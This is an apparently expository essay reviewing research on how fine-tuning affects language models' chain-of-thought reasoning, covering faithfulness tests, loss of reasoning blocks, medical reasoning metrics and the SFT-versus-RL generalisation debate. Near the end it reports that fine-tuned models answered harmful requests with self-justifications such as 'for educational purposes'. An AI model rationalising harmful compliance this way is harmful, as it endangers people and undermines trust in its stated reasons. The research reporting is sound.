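*On the Impact of Fine-Tuning on Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lobo, Agarwal and Lakkaraju, 2024) tests for this damage in GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and the much smaller Llama-3-8B, all now old models. The researchers fine-tuned the models on US medical licensing questions (MedQA), common-sense questions about short passages (CosmosQA) or school math problems (GSM8K). They then tested them on all three sets and on MedMCQA, a collection of Indian medical entrance exam questions. The training targets for MedQA and CosmosQA contained only answers. Those for GSM8K included worked steps, because training on answers alone did not readily improve accuracy there.

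The researchers measured faithfulness by altering a model's written reasoning and checking whether its final answer changed. In one example, a 16-year-old girl fell on her outstretched hand. Her wrist is swollen and tender near the base of the thumb, but the X-rays look normal. GPT-3.5, fine-tuned on MedQA, reasoned in four steps. It restated the case, suggested a fracture of the scaphoid (a small wrist bone), noted that early X-rays can miss one, and recommended a cast that keeps the thumb still, with new X-rays in two weeks.

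In the *truncation test*, Lobo and colleagues keep only the beginning of the reasoning and ask the model for its answer. If step $i$ of $N$ is the earliest point at which the model gives its eventual answer, they count $i/N$ of the reasoning as faithful. Given only the first of the four steps, which restates the case, the model still chose the cast, so a quarter of its reasoning would count as faithful.

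The *filler test* replaces the later steps with dots, and the model again chose the cast. Its answer was also the same in the *paraphrase test*, where a language model rewords the later steps without changing their meaning.

An unchanged answer counts against faithfulness in the truncation and filler tests, because the model evidently didn't need the missing steps. In the paraphrase test, it counts in favor of faithfulness, because it is taken to mean that the answer depended on the argument rather than the exact wording. The wrist case shows a weakness in this interpretation, since a model that ignores its written reasoning will also keep its answer when someone rewords that reasoning. The paraphrase test can therefore detect a model's dependence on particular words but can't establish that it depends on the argument.

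The truncation and filler tests have a limit too. The model may have suspected a scaphoid fracture as soon as it processed the case. The later steps would then describe its reasons correctly, even though it didn't need to write them down. Strictly, these tests measure whether the answer depends on the text. (Other tests plant a hint in the question and check whether the written reasoning mentions it.)

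### One sentence, ten times

After fine-tuning, all three models were less accurate on GSM8K when they reasoned before answering. The drop was largest for Llama, whose accuracy with written reasoning fell on all four test sets. The GPT models generally became more accurate on most sets when they answered directly. A developer who checked only direct answers could conclude that fine-tuning had helped, even though users who asked for reasoning got worse results.

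Llama's reasoning also became less faithful by these tests. After training on MedQA or CosmosQA, the model generally kept its answer more often when the researchers cut the reasoning short or blanked it out. On average it also changed its answer more often when they paraphrased the reasoning, which suggests that its answers had come to depend more on the wording and less on the content. Lobo and colleagues repeated the experiment with three sizes of adapter, the small set of added weights trained in place of the full model. Faithfulness on the medical and common-sense questions fell with all three.

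Their most striking example is a 45-year-old man who wears contact lenses and has pain and blurry vision in one eye. Llama, fine-tuned on CosmosQA, wrote ten reasoning steps. In each, it wrote that the patient had eye pain, blurry vision or both, and that this was serious and needed immediate attention. It then diagnosed herpes zoster keratitis, a shingles infection of the cornea, though none of the steps mentioned an infection. CosmosQA has nothing to do with medicine, so the case shows that unrelated fine-tuning can damage medical reasoning.

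Before fine-tuning, the model's reasoning looked much better. It considered the man's contact lenses and his work with small children. It also described a branching ulcer in a photograph, although it was a text model and had received no photograph. From this it concluded that he had herpes simplex keratitis, but it then gave a different infection, herpes zoster keratitis, as its final answer. A doctor would reject the fine-tuned model's repeated sentence at a glance, but might well accept this earlier reasoning.

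Lobo and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning barely affected the GPT models' faithfulness because larger models need smaller changes to their weights. That may be right, but GPT-4's faithfulness couldn't have fallen much, since cutting its reasoning short mostly left its answers unchanged even before fine-tuning. The training methods also differed. The researchers fine-tuned the GPT models through OpenAI's service and fine-tuned Llama themselves, using a version compressed to 4 bits per weight.

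Different training settings also make it harder to compare the datasets. Llama's reasoning was less faithful after training on MedQA answers than after training on GSM8K's worked steps. Leaving out the steps may explain this, but the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, was also 20 times higher for MedQA. The larger updates may have caused some of the loss in faithfulness.

### Newer models can stop writing reasoning at all

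Many newer models learn to write their reasoning in a marked block before the answer, even without being prompted to. In *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026) checked whether four such models still did this after ordinary fine-tuning. They trained the models on chemistry questions with target responses that had a short explanation and an answer but no reasoning block, so this was not strictly answer-only training. Every 100 updates, they counted the responses with a complete, non-empty block.

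In two models, Qwen3-8B and Nemotron-7B, the share fell to 0% on chemistry questions while accuracy kept rising, to between 50% and 57%. A third, a version of Llama trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, also fell to 0% when the training examples had no block, but it still reasoned in 71% of its responses when they had an empty one. The fourth, Olmo-3-7B, ended at about 60%, mostly because it started blocks and didn't finish them.

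Some of the change carried over to math problems that were not in the training data. Qwen3-8B wrote a valid block for only 60% of GSM8K problems in one of the two formats, and its overall accuracy was 80%. Where it did write one, it was right 98% of the time. The remaining 40% of responses must then have been right only about 53% of the time, since

$$0.60\times 0.98+0.40\times 0.53\approx 0.80$$

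This doesn't prove that the missing reasoning caused the errors, because the model may have skipped it on harder problems. But it suggests that the model could still reason well when it wrote its reasoning out. In a small check, another model also judged the remaining reasoning to be about as correct as before. Skipping the reasoning is a different kind of damage from the repeated sentence in the eye case.

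If a training example contains an empty reasoning block, the model lowers its loss by making an empty block more probable. Twist and colleagues therefore left the empty block out of the loss, so that the model learned only from the answer. With this change, Qwen3-8B and Nemotron-7B kept much more of their reasoning on chemistry questions and nearly all of it on math and programming. But Qwen3-8B was less accurate on the new task, peaking at 44% to 47%, compared with 55% when it trained on reasoning that GPT-5-mini had written for the same questions.

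Training on GPT-5-mini's reasoning was not always the better choice. It kept the Llama model's blocks almost intact, but left Olmo-3-7B with valid blocks on only 22% of the math problems. These results come from small models, with two training runs each, and counting blocks does not measure faithfulness. They extend Lobo and colleagues' main warning to a newer kind of model. A hospital that fine-tunes such a model on its own question-answer pairs could see accuracy rise without noticing that the reasoning it meant to keep on file was missing.

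### More true statements, less information per step

An obvious remedy is to include reasoning in the training targets. *KNOWLEDGE or REASONING?* (2025) examined how this affects the text a model writes. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, a general language model, on about 40,000 medical questions with written reasoning, and ran a parallel experiment in mathematics. They used GPT-4o to split each response into $t$ steps, then scored the reasoning in two ways.

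The *Knowledge Index* is the share of steps that agree with medical textbooks. GPT-4o turns the medical claim in a step into a question, uses the question to find the relevant textbook material, and judges whether the step is consistent with it. With $c_i=1$ for a consistent step and 0 otherwise,

$$\text{KI}=\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t}c_i$$

One response in the paper correctly traces a patient's hearing loss to chemotherapy, but then includes the claim that the drug carboplatin works by generating free radicals. Carboplatin actually works by cross-linking DNA, so that step would score 0.

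*Information Gain* measures how much each step helps a language model predict the correct answer. It uses perplexity, which for a one-token answer is 1 divided by the answer's probability. A probability of 1/8 gives a perplexity of 8, and a probability of 1/2 gives 2. (For longer answers, it uses the geometric mean of the token probabilities.) If $\text{PPL}_i$ is the perplexity of the correct answer after step $i$, then

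$$\Delta I=\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t}\left(\text{PPL}_{i-1}-\text{PPL}_i\right)$$

In medicine, fine-tuning raised the Knowledge Index from 49.71% to 63.40% and lowered Information Gain from 0.39 to 0.22. In mathematics, Information Gain fell from 0.13 to 0.09. The researchers conclude that supervised fine-tuning tends to add domain knowledge but weaken reasoning. They report the average fall in Information Gain as both 38.9% and 37.1%. The smaller figure is close to the average of the medical and mathematical percentage falls, and the discrepancy is too small to affect the argument.

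A more serious problem is what the score rewards. In the sum, each intermediate perplexity appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so all of them cancel except the first and last:

$$\Delta I=\frac{\text{PPL}_0-\text{PPL}_t}{t}$$

Information Gain is therefore the total fall in perplexity divided by the number of steps. If the reasoning takes perplexity from 8 to 2, it scores 2 with three steps and 1 with six, even though the answer ends up equally predictable.

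Padding can also raise the Knowledge Index. Suppose a model writes four steps, one of them false, and perplexity falls from 8 to 2. The Knowledge Index is 75% and Information Gain is 1.5. If the model adds four true but useless statements, the Knowledge Index rises to 87.5% and Information Gain falls to 0.75. The argument is the same, but the model now appears to know more and reason worse.

A plausible amount of padding could produce the medical result. If the total fall in perplexity stayed the same, making responses about 1.8 times as long would lower Information Gain from 0.39 to 0.22. For the Knowledge Index to reach 63.40%, about four in five of the added steps would have to be true. The researchers describe the fine-tuned model as adding redundant steps. But none of this shows that the argument stayed equally good. Checking that would require the total fall in perplexity as well as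 the fall per step.

The untrained Qwen2.5-7B calculates the perplexities, so the score measures how informative the text is to that model. But a fine-tuned model can write informative text without using it to reach its own answer. The untrained model is also one of the models being compared. Reasoning in its own style might be easier for it to use, which would make it look better and fine-tuning look more harmful.

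The fine-tuned model's Information Gain of 0.22 matches the mean of three of the five medical test sets, while the Knowledge Index of 63.40% is the mean of all five. Over all five, its Information Gain is 2.35, because MedMCQA scores 9.29 while MedQA scores 0.16. Information Gain is a difference in perplexity, so a drop from 50 to 40 counts ten times as much as a drop from 2 to 1, although the first raises a one-token answer's probability from 2% to 2.5% and the second raises it from 50% to 100%.

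When the researchers added reinforcement learning after fine-tuning, average accuracy rose from 52.8% to 60.0%, but five-set Information Gain barely changed, from 2.347 to 2.348, and the Knowledge Index rose by less than a point. Neither score captured much of whatever made the model more accurate. The result is good evidence that fine-tuning made the text more factual and probably wordier, but weak evidence that it made the model reason worse.

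### Training on doctors' reasons

*MedCaseReasoning* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) took its reasoning from published case reports, in which doctors explain how they reached a diagnosis, instead of distilling it from a stronger model. The researchers used language models to turn the reports into 14,489 cases, each with a description of the patient, the doctors' reasons and the final diagnosis. Four physicians checked 100 cases and judged the reasons faithful to the report and clinically relevant in 93% of them.

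The reasons were lists, so a model had to turn them into continuous text for training. Because a stronger model might have added some of its own knowledge, Wu and colleagues had each model write the text it would later train on.

They measured *reasoning recall*, the share of the doctors' reasons that also appear in the model's reasoning. If $R$ is the set of reasons in the case report and $T$ the set in the model's text, recall for that case is

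$$\frac{|R\cap T|}{|R|}$$

Three small models improved on 897 test cases:

| Model | Doctors' reasons recalled | Right on a single attempt | Right at least once in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 45% → 49% | 16% → 28% | 33% → 48% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 32% → 49% | 17% → 25% | 29% → 43% |
| MedReason-8B | 41% → 52% | 25% → 30% | 38% → 50% |

On average, accuracy over ten attempts rose by 41% relative to its starting value and recall by 29%. (The abstract swaps these two figures.) The models also improved on 302 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* that were not in the training data. On these, Llama's accuracy over ten attempts rose from 21% to 31%. The cases are longer and come from a different source, so the models had learned something about diagnosis beyond the style of the training set.

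The recall figures are harder to interpret. Longer responses tend to have higher recall because they have more chances to mention each reason, and length and recall were closely correlated across the models in the study (r = 0.79). Information Gain has the opposite bias, so a model that started writing more after fine-tuning could look worse at reasoning in *KNOWLEDGE or REASONING?* and better in *MedCaseReasoning*. The selection of responses can also affect recall. When at least one of ten attempts was correct, Wu and colleagues scored the reasoning from a correct one. Fine-tuning made correct attempts more common, so if correct responses tend to include more of the doctors' reasons, some of the rise in recall follows from the rise in accuracy.

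Recall also doesn't penalize false statements that a model adds. In one case, a patient had psychosis after a liver transplant for Wilson disease, which causes copper to build up in the body. The original Llama gave one of the doctors' three reasons and attributed the psychosis to the transplant. After fine-tuning, it gave all three reasons, scoring three out of three, and reached the doctors' diagnosis of schizophrenia. But the same response also ruled out organ rejection from missed medication because the level of the anti-rejection drug was low. This is backwards, since missed doses would lower the level.

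Other researchers made MedReason-8B by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on synthetic medical reasoning. Before Wu and colleagues trained it further, it was more accurate than the original Llama on a single attempt (25% against 16%) but recalled slightly fewer of the doctors' reasons (41% against 45%). So training on written reasoning can improve a model's diagnoses without bringing its explanations closer to a doctor's. Training on doctors' own reasons improved both, at least by these measures. Wu and colleagues did not report results for a model trained on the same cases to give only the diagnosis, so their main results don't show how much the reasons contributed.

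### How much do the steps add to the answers?

In *Disentangling Knowledge and Reasoning in Medical Large Language Models*, Thapa, Wu and colleagues (2025) made that comparison on three other training sets. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B twice on each set, once with the written reasoning and once with only the questions and answers.

They also split the test questions by whether they mostly require knowledge or reasoning. "Which gene regulates dentin mineralization?" mostly requires recalling a fact, while a question about a mechanic with sudden breathlessness, narrow pupils and wheezing requires several steps. A classifier trained on expert labels sorted the questions from 11 medical test sets and put only 32.8% in the reasoning group. It agreed with the experts 81% of the time, about as often as a medical expert who labeled the same questions independently. Sorting the questions by length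 alone gave 72% agreement, so the reasoning label partly reflects how long a question is.

| Llama-3.1-8B | Knowledge questions | Reasoning questions | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training, answers directly | 48.4% | 36.0% | 44.4% |
| No training, prompted to reason | 56.9% | 40.7% | 51.6% |
| medical-o1, answers only | 55.1% | 41.7% | 50.7% |
| medical-o1, with reasoning | 56.6% | 42.1% | 51.9% |
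| MedReason, answers only | 55.1% | 44.4% | 51.6% |
| MedReason, with reasoning | 54.9% | 41.2% | 50.4% |
| m23k, answers only | 52.5% | 38.3% | 47.8% |
| m23k, with reasoning | 60.5% | 47.1% | 56.1% |

Adding the reasoning to the training data barely changed the model's score on reasoning questions when the data was medical-o1, which *KNOWLEDGE or REASONING?* also used. It lowered the score by about three points with MedReason and raised it by nearly nine with m23k. Tests with a Qwen model showed a similar pattern. Researchers have also compared training on labels alone with training on reasoning for chest X-rays.

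DeepSeek-R1 wrote the m23k reasoning, which was much longer than the GPT-4o reasoning in the other two sets. The teacher, length and choice of questions all changed together, so the experiment can't show which of them mattered. The results do show that written reasoning isn't always the better training target. They also suggest that answers alone can teach something useful for harder questions, since the answer-only MedReason model beat the untrained model on reasoning questions even when the untrained model reasoned before answering.

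Prompting the untrained model to reason raised its overall accuracy from 44.4% to 51.6%, as much as most of the fine-tuning did. Some of the benefit of training on reasoning may therefore come from getting the model to write before it answers, which it could already do.

In a further test, the researchers started the model's response with a sentence saying that the answer was probably a particular wrong option but that it needed more thought, and let the model continue. The original Llama's accuracy fell from 44.4% to 29.3%, while the accuracy of the version fine-tuned on MedReason's reasoning fell from 50.4% to 24.4%. The fine-tuned model therefore did better than the original on normal questions but worse after a wrong start. A plausible explanation is that a model gets no practice in correcting a mistake when the reasoning it trains on always goes smoothly to the right answer.

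The remedy fits that explanation. Thapa and colleagues gave each m23k training example a 25% chance of beginning with a wrong suggestion that the reasoning then corrected. Before this training, a wrong start cut accuracy by 19% in relative terms. Afterward it cut accuracy by 5%, and accuracy on normal questions rose slightly.

*Multilingual Medical Reasoning for Question Answering with Large Language Models* (Ferrazzi, Soroa and Agerri, 2025) compared training a model on reasoning with including it in the prompt. A larger model wrote about 500,000 explanations in English, Italian and Spanish, using medical articles from Wikipedia. Fine-tuning on them raised Llama3-8B's average accuracy by 4.0 points and Qwen3-8B's by 2.7, compared with a prompt that contained two example questions and their answers. Adding the explanations to those two examples, with no training, raised accuracy by 6.2 and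 7.5 points. The examples were chosen for their similarity to the test question, so their explanations may have supplied useful facts as well as a pattern to follow.

Ferrazzi and colleagues gave the larger model the correct answer before it wrote each explanation, and they discarded the few explanations that reached a different one. This is a sensible way to get accurate training data, but it means that each explanation justifies an answer the larger model already had. A model trained on these explanations may learn to write justifications too. Doctors' case reports have a milder version of the same problem, because doctors write them after making the diagnosis.

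### Ten faulty examples

If fine-tuning mainly teaches a model to write in a certain way, the content of the examples should matter less than one would expect. *The Emperor's New Reasoning* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with math problems. According to Yu and colleagues, it found that even ten examples with corrupted content could substantially improve a model's reasoning performance.

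Ten examples are far too few to teach much mathematics, especially if they are wrong. The model must already have had most of the ability, and training got it to write in a form that let it use that ability. Writing steps down can itself make a problem easier, as it did with the two-step lookups. A model can learn to write steps from faulty examples and then write correct ones of its own, so its reasoning can be real even if what it learned from training was a format.

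*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Robustness in Finetuned Reasoning Models* supports this account with an analysis of models' internal features. It found that SFT reuses reasoning abilities from the original model rather than creating new ones. When the researchers blocked training from changing the features shared by the original and fine-tuned models, the reasoning disappeared.

There are limits to how bad the examples can be. *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (2025) corrupted digits in worked solutions before training a model on them. With 70% of the digits corrupted, average accuracy was 62%, only 4.3 points below training on correct solutions. With all of them corrupted, it fell to 2.7%. Deleting, inserting or shuffling whole steps was generally much more damaging than changing what the steps contained. The model evidently needed steps in a sensible order and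 at least some correct content.

Several studies have found that reasoning that ends in a wrong answer can still be useful for training. In *Hint Tuning* (2026), a model trained on 1,000 pieces of reasoning scored 50.0% on AIME 2025, a difficult math competition, while a model trained on only the 421 with correct answers scored 43.3%. That is a difference of two problems out of 30. The model trained on all 1,000 also led on a second competition, by 53.3% to 33.3%, but it had more than twice as many examples to learn from. The researchers point out that keeping only correct answers removed many long attempts at hard problems, which may be the most instructive examples.

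*Shape of Thought* (2025) found that model-written reasoning with wrong final answers could be better training material than correct solutions written by people. The suggested reason is that text from a similar model is closer to what the model being trained would already write, so training changes it less. Reasoning that ends in a wrong answer can also be mostly sound, which makes it less harmful to train on than it looks.

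But correctness mattered more in *Reasoning Towards Fairness* (2025), which trained Llama 3.1 8B on reasoning about reading-comprehension questions. Examples with correct answers worked best, a mixture of correct and wrong answers came second, and examples with only wrong answers did significantly worse. Yu and colleagues also cite evidence that SFT can do more than change a model's style. In some studies, SFT increased the number of problems a model could solve at least once in many attempts. In others, models combined simple skills from training to solve more complex problems.

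Medicine probably depends more on content than competition mathematics does. A model can often correct a wrong digit by recalculating, but it can't work out a drug's side effects if it never learned them. In *KNOWLEDGE or REASONING?*, the Knowledge Index tracked accuracy more closely than Information Gain did on four of the five medical test sets. Yet removing the examples whose reasoning hadn't led to the correct answer barely changed average accuracy, which was 52.6%, compared with 52.8% when they were kept.

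Final-answer scores are therefore a poor check on the reasoning used for training. A developer could fine-tune a model on explanations with many false statements, see its accuracy rise, and have no reason to suspect the data. To find the errors, someone with medical knowledge would have to read the steps in both the training examples and the fine-tuned model's output.

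## Does fine-tuning memorise while reinforcement learning generalises?

The case for reinforcement learning (RL) over imitation often rests on one experiment. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) trained the same model with each method on two games, then tested it under changed rules. The paper's title became a slogan, but several later papers dispute it, mostly by changing the fine-tuning data.

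### A card game and a walk through New York

In the card game, GeneralPoints, the model gets four cards and must write an equation that equals 24 and uses each card's number once. During training, jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10, so a hand of 2, 3, 4 and king could be solved with 10 × 3 − 4 − 2. In testing, they counted as 11, 12 and 13, so the same hand needed a different equation, such as 13 + 2 × 4 + 3. The prompt always stated the current rule.

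The other task, V-IRL, simulates walking through real cities with street photographs and written directions. The model learned to turn with compass commands such as "northeast", then had to use relative ones such as "left" and "slightly right". Both tasks had a text version and an image version. In the image versions, the researchers also changed what the model saw between training and testing, from black-suited cards to red ones and from New York routes to 18 routes across nine cities.

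Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, a vision-language model, first received some SFT. Chu and colleagues then trained it further with either more SFT or RL, using equal computing power for each.

| Changed task | Starting point | More SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards as text, new values | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Cards as images, new values | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation as text, new commands | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
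| Navigation with images, new commands | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |
| Cards as images, red suits | 23.6% | 13.7% | 41.2% |
| Navigation with images, other cities | 16.7% | 11.1% | 77.8% |

(The two rows with new commands count single steps, which are much easier to get right than whole routes.)

SFT lowered every score and RL raised every score, but by widely varying amounts. SFT cut one score from 80.8% to 1.3%. On the new card values, the RL model still failed 85% of the time. For other cities, the percentages correspond to a rise from 3 to 14 of the 18 routes with RL and a fall from 3 to 2 with SFT.

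RL also depended on SFT. When the researchers applied RL to the original model in the text card game without SFT first, every run failed. The model wrote long, rambling responses, and the checking program couldn't find an equation in them to reward. Initial SFT stabilized the output format, but RL could not restore performance once too much SFT had pushed a model below 1% on the new commands.

### What else differed between the two methods

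Each SFT example contained one perfect response. The RL model could try again after the checker rejected an attempt, up to five times in the card game, and a test hand counted as solved if any attempt worked. RL improved the score on the new card values by 5.99 points when trained with ten attempts per hand, but by only 0.48 points when trained with one.

In the image versions, the reward also penalised misreading a card or missing a landmark. RL therefore got direct feedback on perception as well as on the answer, which may help explain why it improved card recognition while SFT made it worse. SFT on card images also never got much past 30% under the training rule, despite ten extra runs with different settings. Because the model hadn't learned the original task, these runs are a poor test of whether SFT generalises.

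To test whether the training data was to blame, Chu and colleagues also fine-tuned a model on flawed attempts along with the checker's messages, and it still got worse on the new card values. They concluded that the problem was SFT itself rather than its data, and *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis* (2026) repeats that conclusion. But the face cards still had only one set of values in training, so the test could not show whether varied rules would have helped.

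Neither method trained the model to reason at length in writing. In the card game, the model had to output a short record listing the cards, their numbers and an equation. The experiment is therefore closest to answer-only fine-tuning and provides little evidence about fine-tuning on written reasoning.

### The model that stopped reading the instructions

*Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (Lin, Sang and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison with two text models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. It used the card game and Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. In training, the Sokoban moves were "up", "down", "left" and "right". At test, the moves had new names in the prompt, such as the numbers 1 to 4. After answer-only fine-tuning, Qwen solved 98% of puzzles with the original names and none with new ones.

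In a follow-up test, the prompt asked for the new names, but the scoring program deliberately accepted only the old ones. Qwen scored 93%, which showed that it could still solve the puzzles but was not following the instruction to use the new names. Llama also failed to follow the new rule in the card game. It scored 0% when the prompt and scorer both counted face cards as 5, and 68% when the prompt gave that rule but the scorer still counted them as 10.

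This follows from the training data. If an instruction is identical in every example, reading it never helps to predict the answer, so the loss does not penalise a model that stops reading it. A medical dataset could easily have the same flaw. If every training prompt gives blood glucose in mg/dL, a model could learn to ignore the unit. It could then read 7 mmol/L, a level near the threshold for diabetes, as 7 mg/dL, which would be an emergency.

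The remedy was to vary the instructions. Lin and colleagues gave the Sokoban moves random names in each example and used several values for the face cards. The results for Llama in the card game show how far this goes:

| Training | Original rule | Face cards = 5 | J, Q, K = 11, 12, 13 | A number from 14 to 19 | Five cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 71% | 0% | 0% | 2% | 1% |
| Answers only, varied rules | 82% | 64% | 6% | 4% | 0% |
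| Written reasoning | 96% | 91% | 86% | 80% | 18% |
| Written reasoning, varied rules | 97% | 93% | 89% | 82% | 23% |
| RL | 92% | 87% | 76% | 65% | 37% |

Training on varied rules taught the answer-only model to read the rule, but it still failed when the rule brought in numbers above 10. It may have been recalling an equation for each combination of numbers. Ignoring order, there are only 715 ways to choose four numbers from 1 to 10, and the model trained on 10,000 examples, so it could do well this way until a number above 10 appeared.

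"Memorizes" may therefore be a fair word for the card game, but it fits Sokoban less well. After answer-only training on 6 × 6 grids, Qwen solved 64% of puzzles on 10 × 10 grids, which it can't have memorised, compared with 34% after RL. Each Sokoban label was the next correct move, so the answers were steps of a longer solution, much like the step labels that make parity learnable.

Written reasoning made the largest difference in the card game. On Chu and colleagues' test values, it raised Llama's score from 0% to 86%, while their RL model, which wrote no long reasoning, scored 15%. The models and procedures differ, so this is only a rough comparison, but it suggests that writing out the steps mattered more than the choice between imitation and reward. In Sokoban, written reasoning did not fully solve the instruction problem, and Qwen scored only 22% when arbitrary symbols named the moves.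 Adding varied names raised its score to 100%.

There are two reasons not to read this as a clean win for SFT. The written reasoning came from a Qwen3-8B model that the researchers had first trained with RL on the same games, so RL had helped to produce the data that matched it. The RL opponent was also weak in Sokoban, where Llama solved only 43% of puzzles even under the original rules. (For every method, the researchers reported the checkpoint that did best on average across the tests, including the changed ones. A developer who doesn't know what will change can't choose a model that way.)

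### Worse before it gets better

*Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that Chu and colleagues trained without long written reasoning and that another well-known comparison used only brief training. Ren, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-14B-Base on about 20,000 math problems with long reasoning from a larger model, keeping only responses with correct answers.

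After one pass through the data, math scores had risen a lot, but some other scores had barely moved or had fallen. This looked like the usual failure to generalise. The researchers then continued to eight passes. On several tests outside math, scores first dropped, then rose above the original model's level. Responses became much longer during the drop and shorter again during the recovery, which suggests that the model copied the length of the reasoning before it learned to use the reasoning well.

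Repetition helped even when the number of updates stayed the same. Eight passes through 2,500 examples gave 59.9% on graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond), while one pass through 20,000 examples gave 46.8%.

This pattern doesn't hold for all fine-tuning. Yu and colleagues cite a study in which out-of-distribution performance rose and then declined. In Lin and colleagues' answer-only runs, accuracy under new instructions usually rose briefly before collapsing. Stopping early would have helped those models, though it would have hurt the ones that learned from long reasoning.

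The content of the training data made a large difference too:

| Training data for Qwen3-14B-Base | Math (MATH500) | Programming (LiveCodeBench) | Science (GPQA-Diamond) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 77.8% | 37.5% | 44.1% |
| Math with long reasoning | 95.1% | 55.1% | 63.3% |
| Same problems, final worked solutions only | 82.4% | 40.3% | 48.3% |
| Same problems, short human solutions | 74.8% | 20.4% | 38.4% |
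| Number game with long reasoning | 91.5% | 43.8% | 53.0% |

The human solutions were of mixed quality and often skipped steps, and training on them nearly halved the programming score. Countdown is a number game very close to GeneralPoints, in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Fine-tuning on long reasoning about Countdown alone raised the model's score on science questions by nine points. The game contains no science, so the model must have gained something more general, perhaps the habit of checking a result and backing up after a failed attempt.

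The benefits depended on the model. A version with 1.7 billion parameters gained little or got worse when trained on the same math data. The larger models that gained reasoning ability also became less safe. When Ren and colleagues gave them harmful requests, 67.3% of their responses contained self-justifications such as "for educational purposes", up from 6.3% before training.

Ren and colleagues also compared SFT with GRPO, using the same model, questions and number of updates. SFT did better on all five reasoning tests, but they don't claim that it is better in general, and the two methods used different amounts of computing power.

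### One solution per question, or eight

RL produces many attempts at each question, while a fine-tuning dataset often has only one response to each. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* how much of the gap in generalisation between the two methods comes from this difference. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on math and tested it on twelve sets of questions from other areas. RL raised the average score on these sets from 33.8% to 43.8%.

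With one correct response per question, SFT reached 34.9% when the responses came from an outside teacher, Qwen3-14B, and 38.7% when they came from an RL-trained version of the model being fine-tuned. The researchers then used eight responses per question to match RL, for a total of about 138,000 examples, most with wrong final answers. SFT now reached 36.7% on the teacher's data and 43.7% on the RL-trained model's data, and the latter was practically the same as RL. A mixture of 90% RL-trained responses and 10% teacher responses gave 44.4%.

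It is safer to read that last result as a tie with RL, although Hou and colleagues describe it as better. The lead is 0.6 points, each average has a standard error of about 0.4, and they did not repeat the training runs.

On MMLU-Pro, where questions have up to ten options, the model trained on one teacher response per question scored 1.1%, far below random guessing, and it scored 0.8% on a variant of the same test. The most likely explanation is that the scoring program couldn't find its answers. These two tests account for about 70% of the gap between this model's average and the RL model's. On the other ten tests, the averages are 37.5% for the original model, 41.7% after SFT on teacher data and 44.7% after RL. So SFT on an outside teacher's reasoning did generalize, and much of the apparent gap may have come from answer format. Training on math didn't improve the score on HEAD-QA, the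 only healthcare test. It stayed at 33.6% after RL and was slightly lower for every SFT version in this comparison.

To see what the extra responses contributed, the researchers used a language model to label the solution methods in them, such as symmetry arguments or proof by contradiction. The model found 138 methods. Of these, 101 appeared at least 100 times with one response per question, compared with 132 with eight responses.

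They also prove a version of the slogan for a very simple model, a transformer with one layer. Each question has $K$ correct answers, one per solution method, and each method has a clue. Training prompts can contain all of a question's clues, but a test prompt contains only one, so only the matching method works. Let $p$ be that method's share of the fine-tuning examples for the question. For large $K$,

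$$p\ge\frac{1}{\log K}\;\Rightarrow\;\text{SFT error}=O(K^{-3}),\qquad p\le\frac{1}{K}\;\Rightarrow\;\text{SFT accuracy}\le\frac{1}{2}$$

Reinforcement learning has an error of $O(K^{-3})$ for every method. The imitation loss strengthens the link between a clue and its answer according to how often the method that uses it appears in the data, so the links for rare methods stay weak. In reinforcement learning, every correct answer earns the same reward, so the links grow evenly across methods.

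The theorem's guarantee for SFT is weaker than it may seem. The shares add up to 1, so at most $\log K$ methods can meet the first condition, which means at most six out of 1,000. The proof also makes a favourable assumption for RL by using the exact average reward over all possible answers, including ones that a real model might never try.

### Which explanation do the experiments support?

Researchers have proposed three main, overlapping reasons for RL's advantage. An RL model learns from *its own outputs*, so training mostly strengthens what it already sometimes writes. As a result, it *stays close to the original model* and forgets less. It also makes many attempts at each problem, so it learns from *a wider range of solutions*.

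The first reason has some support in the imitation loss, which pushes hardest on text that the model considers unlikely. For a target token with probability $p$, the gradient is

$$\nabla(-\log p)=-\frac{1}{p}\nabla p$$

The factor $1/p$ is 2 for a token with probability 0.5 and 100 for one with probability 0.01. Dynamic fine-tuning multiplies the loss by $p$ to cancel this factor. *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis* reports that ordinary SFT lowered a Qwen math model's score on a hard competition from 6.68% to 2.48%, while dynamic fine-tuning raised it to 8.56%, so the loss function matters as well as the data. But Ren and colleagues note that this work used data of uneven quality, from the same collection as the human solutions that were so damaging in their own experiment. Reducing the influence of unlikely text may help most when much of that text is bad.

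Closeness to the original model is easier to test, because a trainer can impose it. Lin and colleagues cite two studies in which RL models stayed closer to their starting point than SFT models, and then added a penalty for changing the weights during answer-only SFT. In Sokoban with numbered moves, a strong penalty took Llama from 0% to 62%, but its score with the original names fell from 92% to 77%. In the card game, the same penalty left it at 15% even under the original rule. Closeness helped the model to keep reading instructions, at the price of learning less, and varied instructions worked better. (A second kind of penalty limited changes in the model's outputs. Two rows of its Sokoban results are identical for both models, which looks like a copying error.)

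Hou and colleagues' experiment separates the effect of the data's source from the effect of its amount. More responses added 5.0 points when they came from the RL-trained model and only 1.8 when they came from the teacher. Training on a fixed file of responses matched RL, so a model need not generate text during its own training to do as well. The experiment doesn't show why the RL-trained model's responses were better. They were closer to the original model's style, but they also contained whatever the model had learned from RL. Training on correct responses from the original model, before any RL, would help separate these two explanations.

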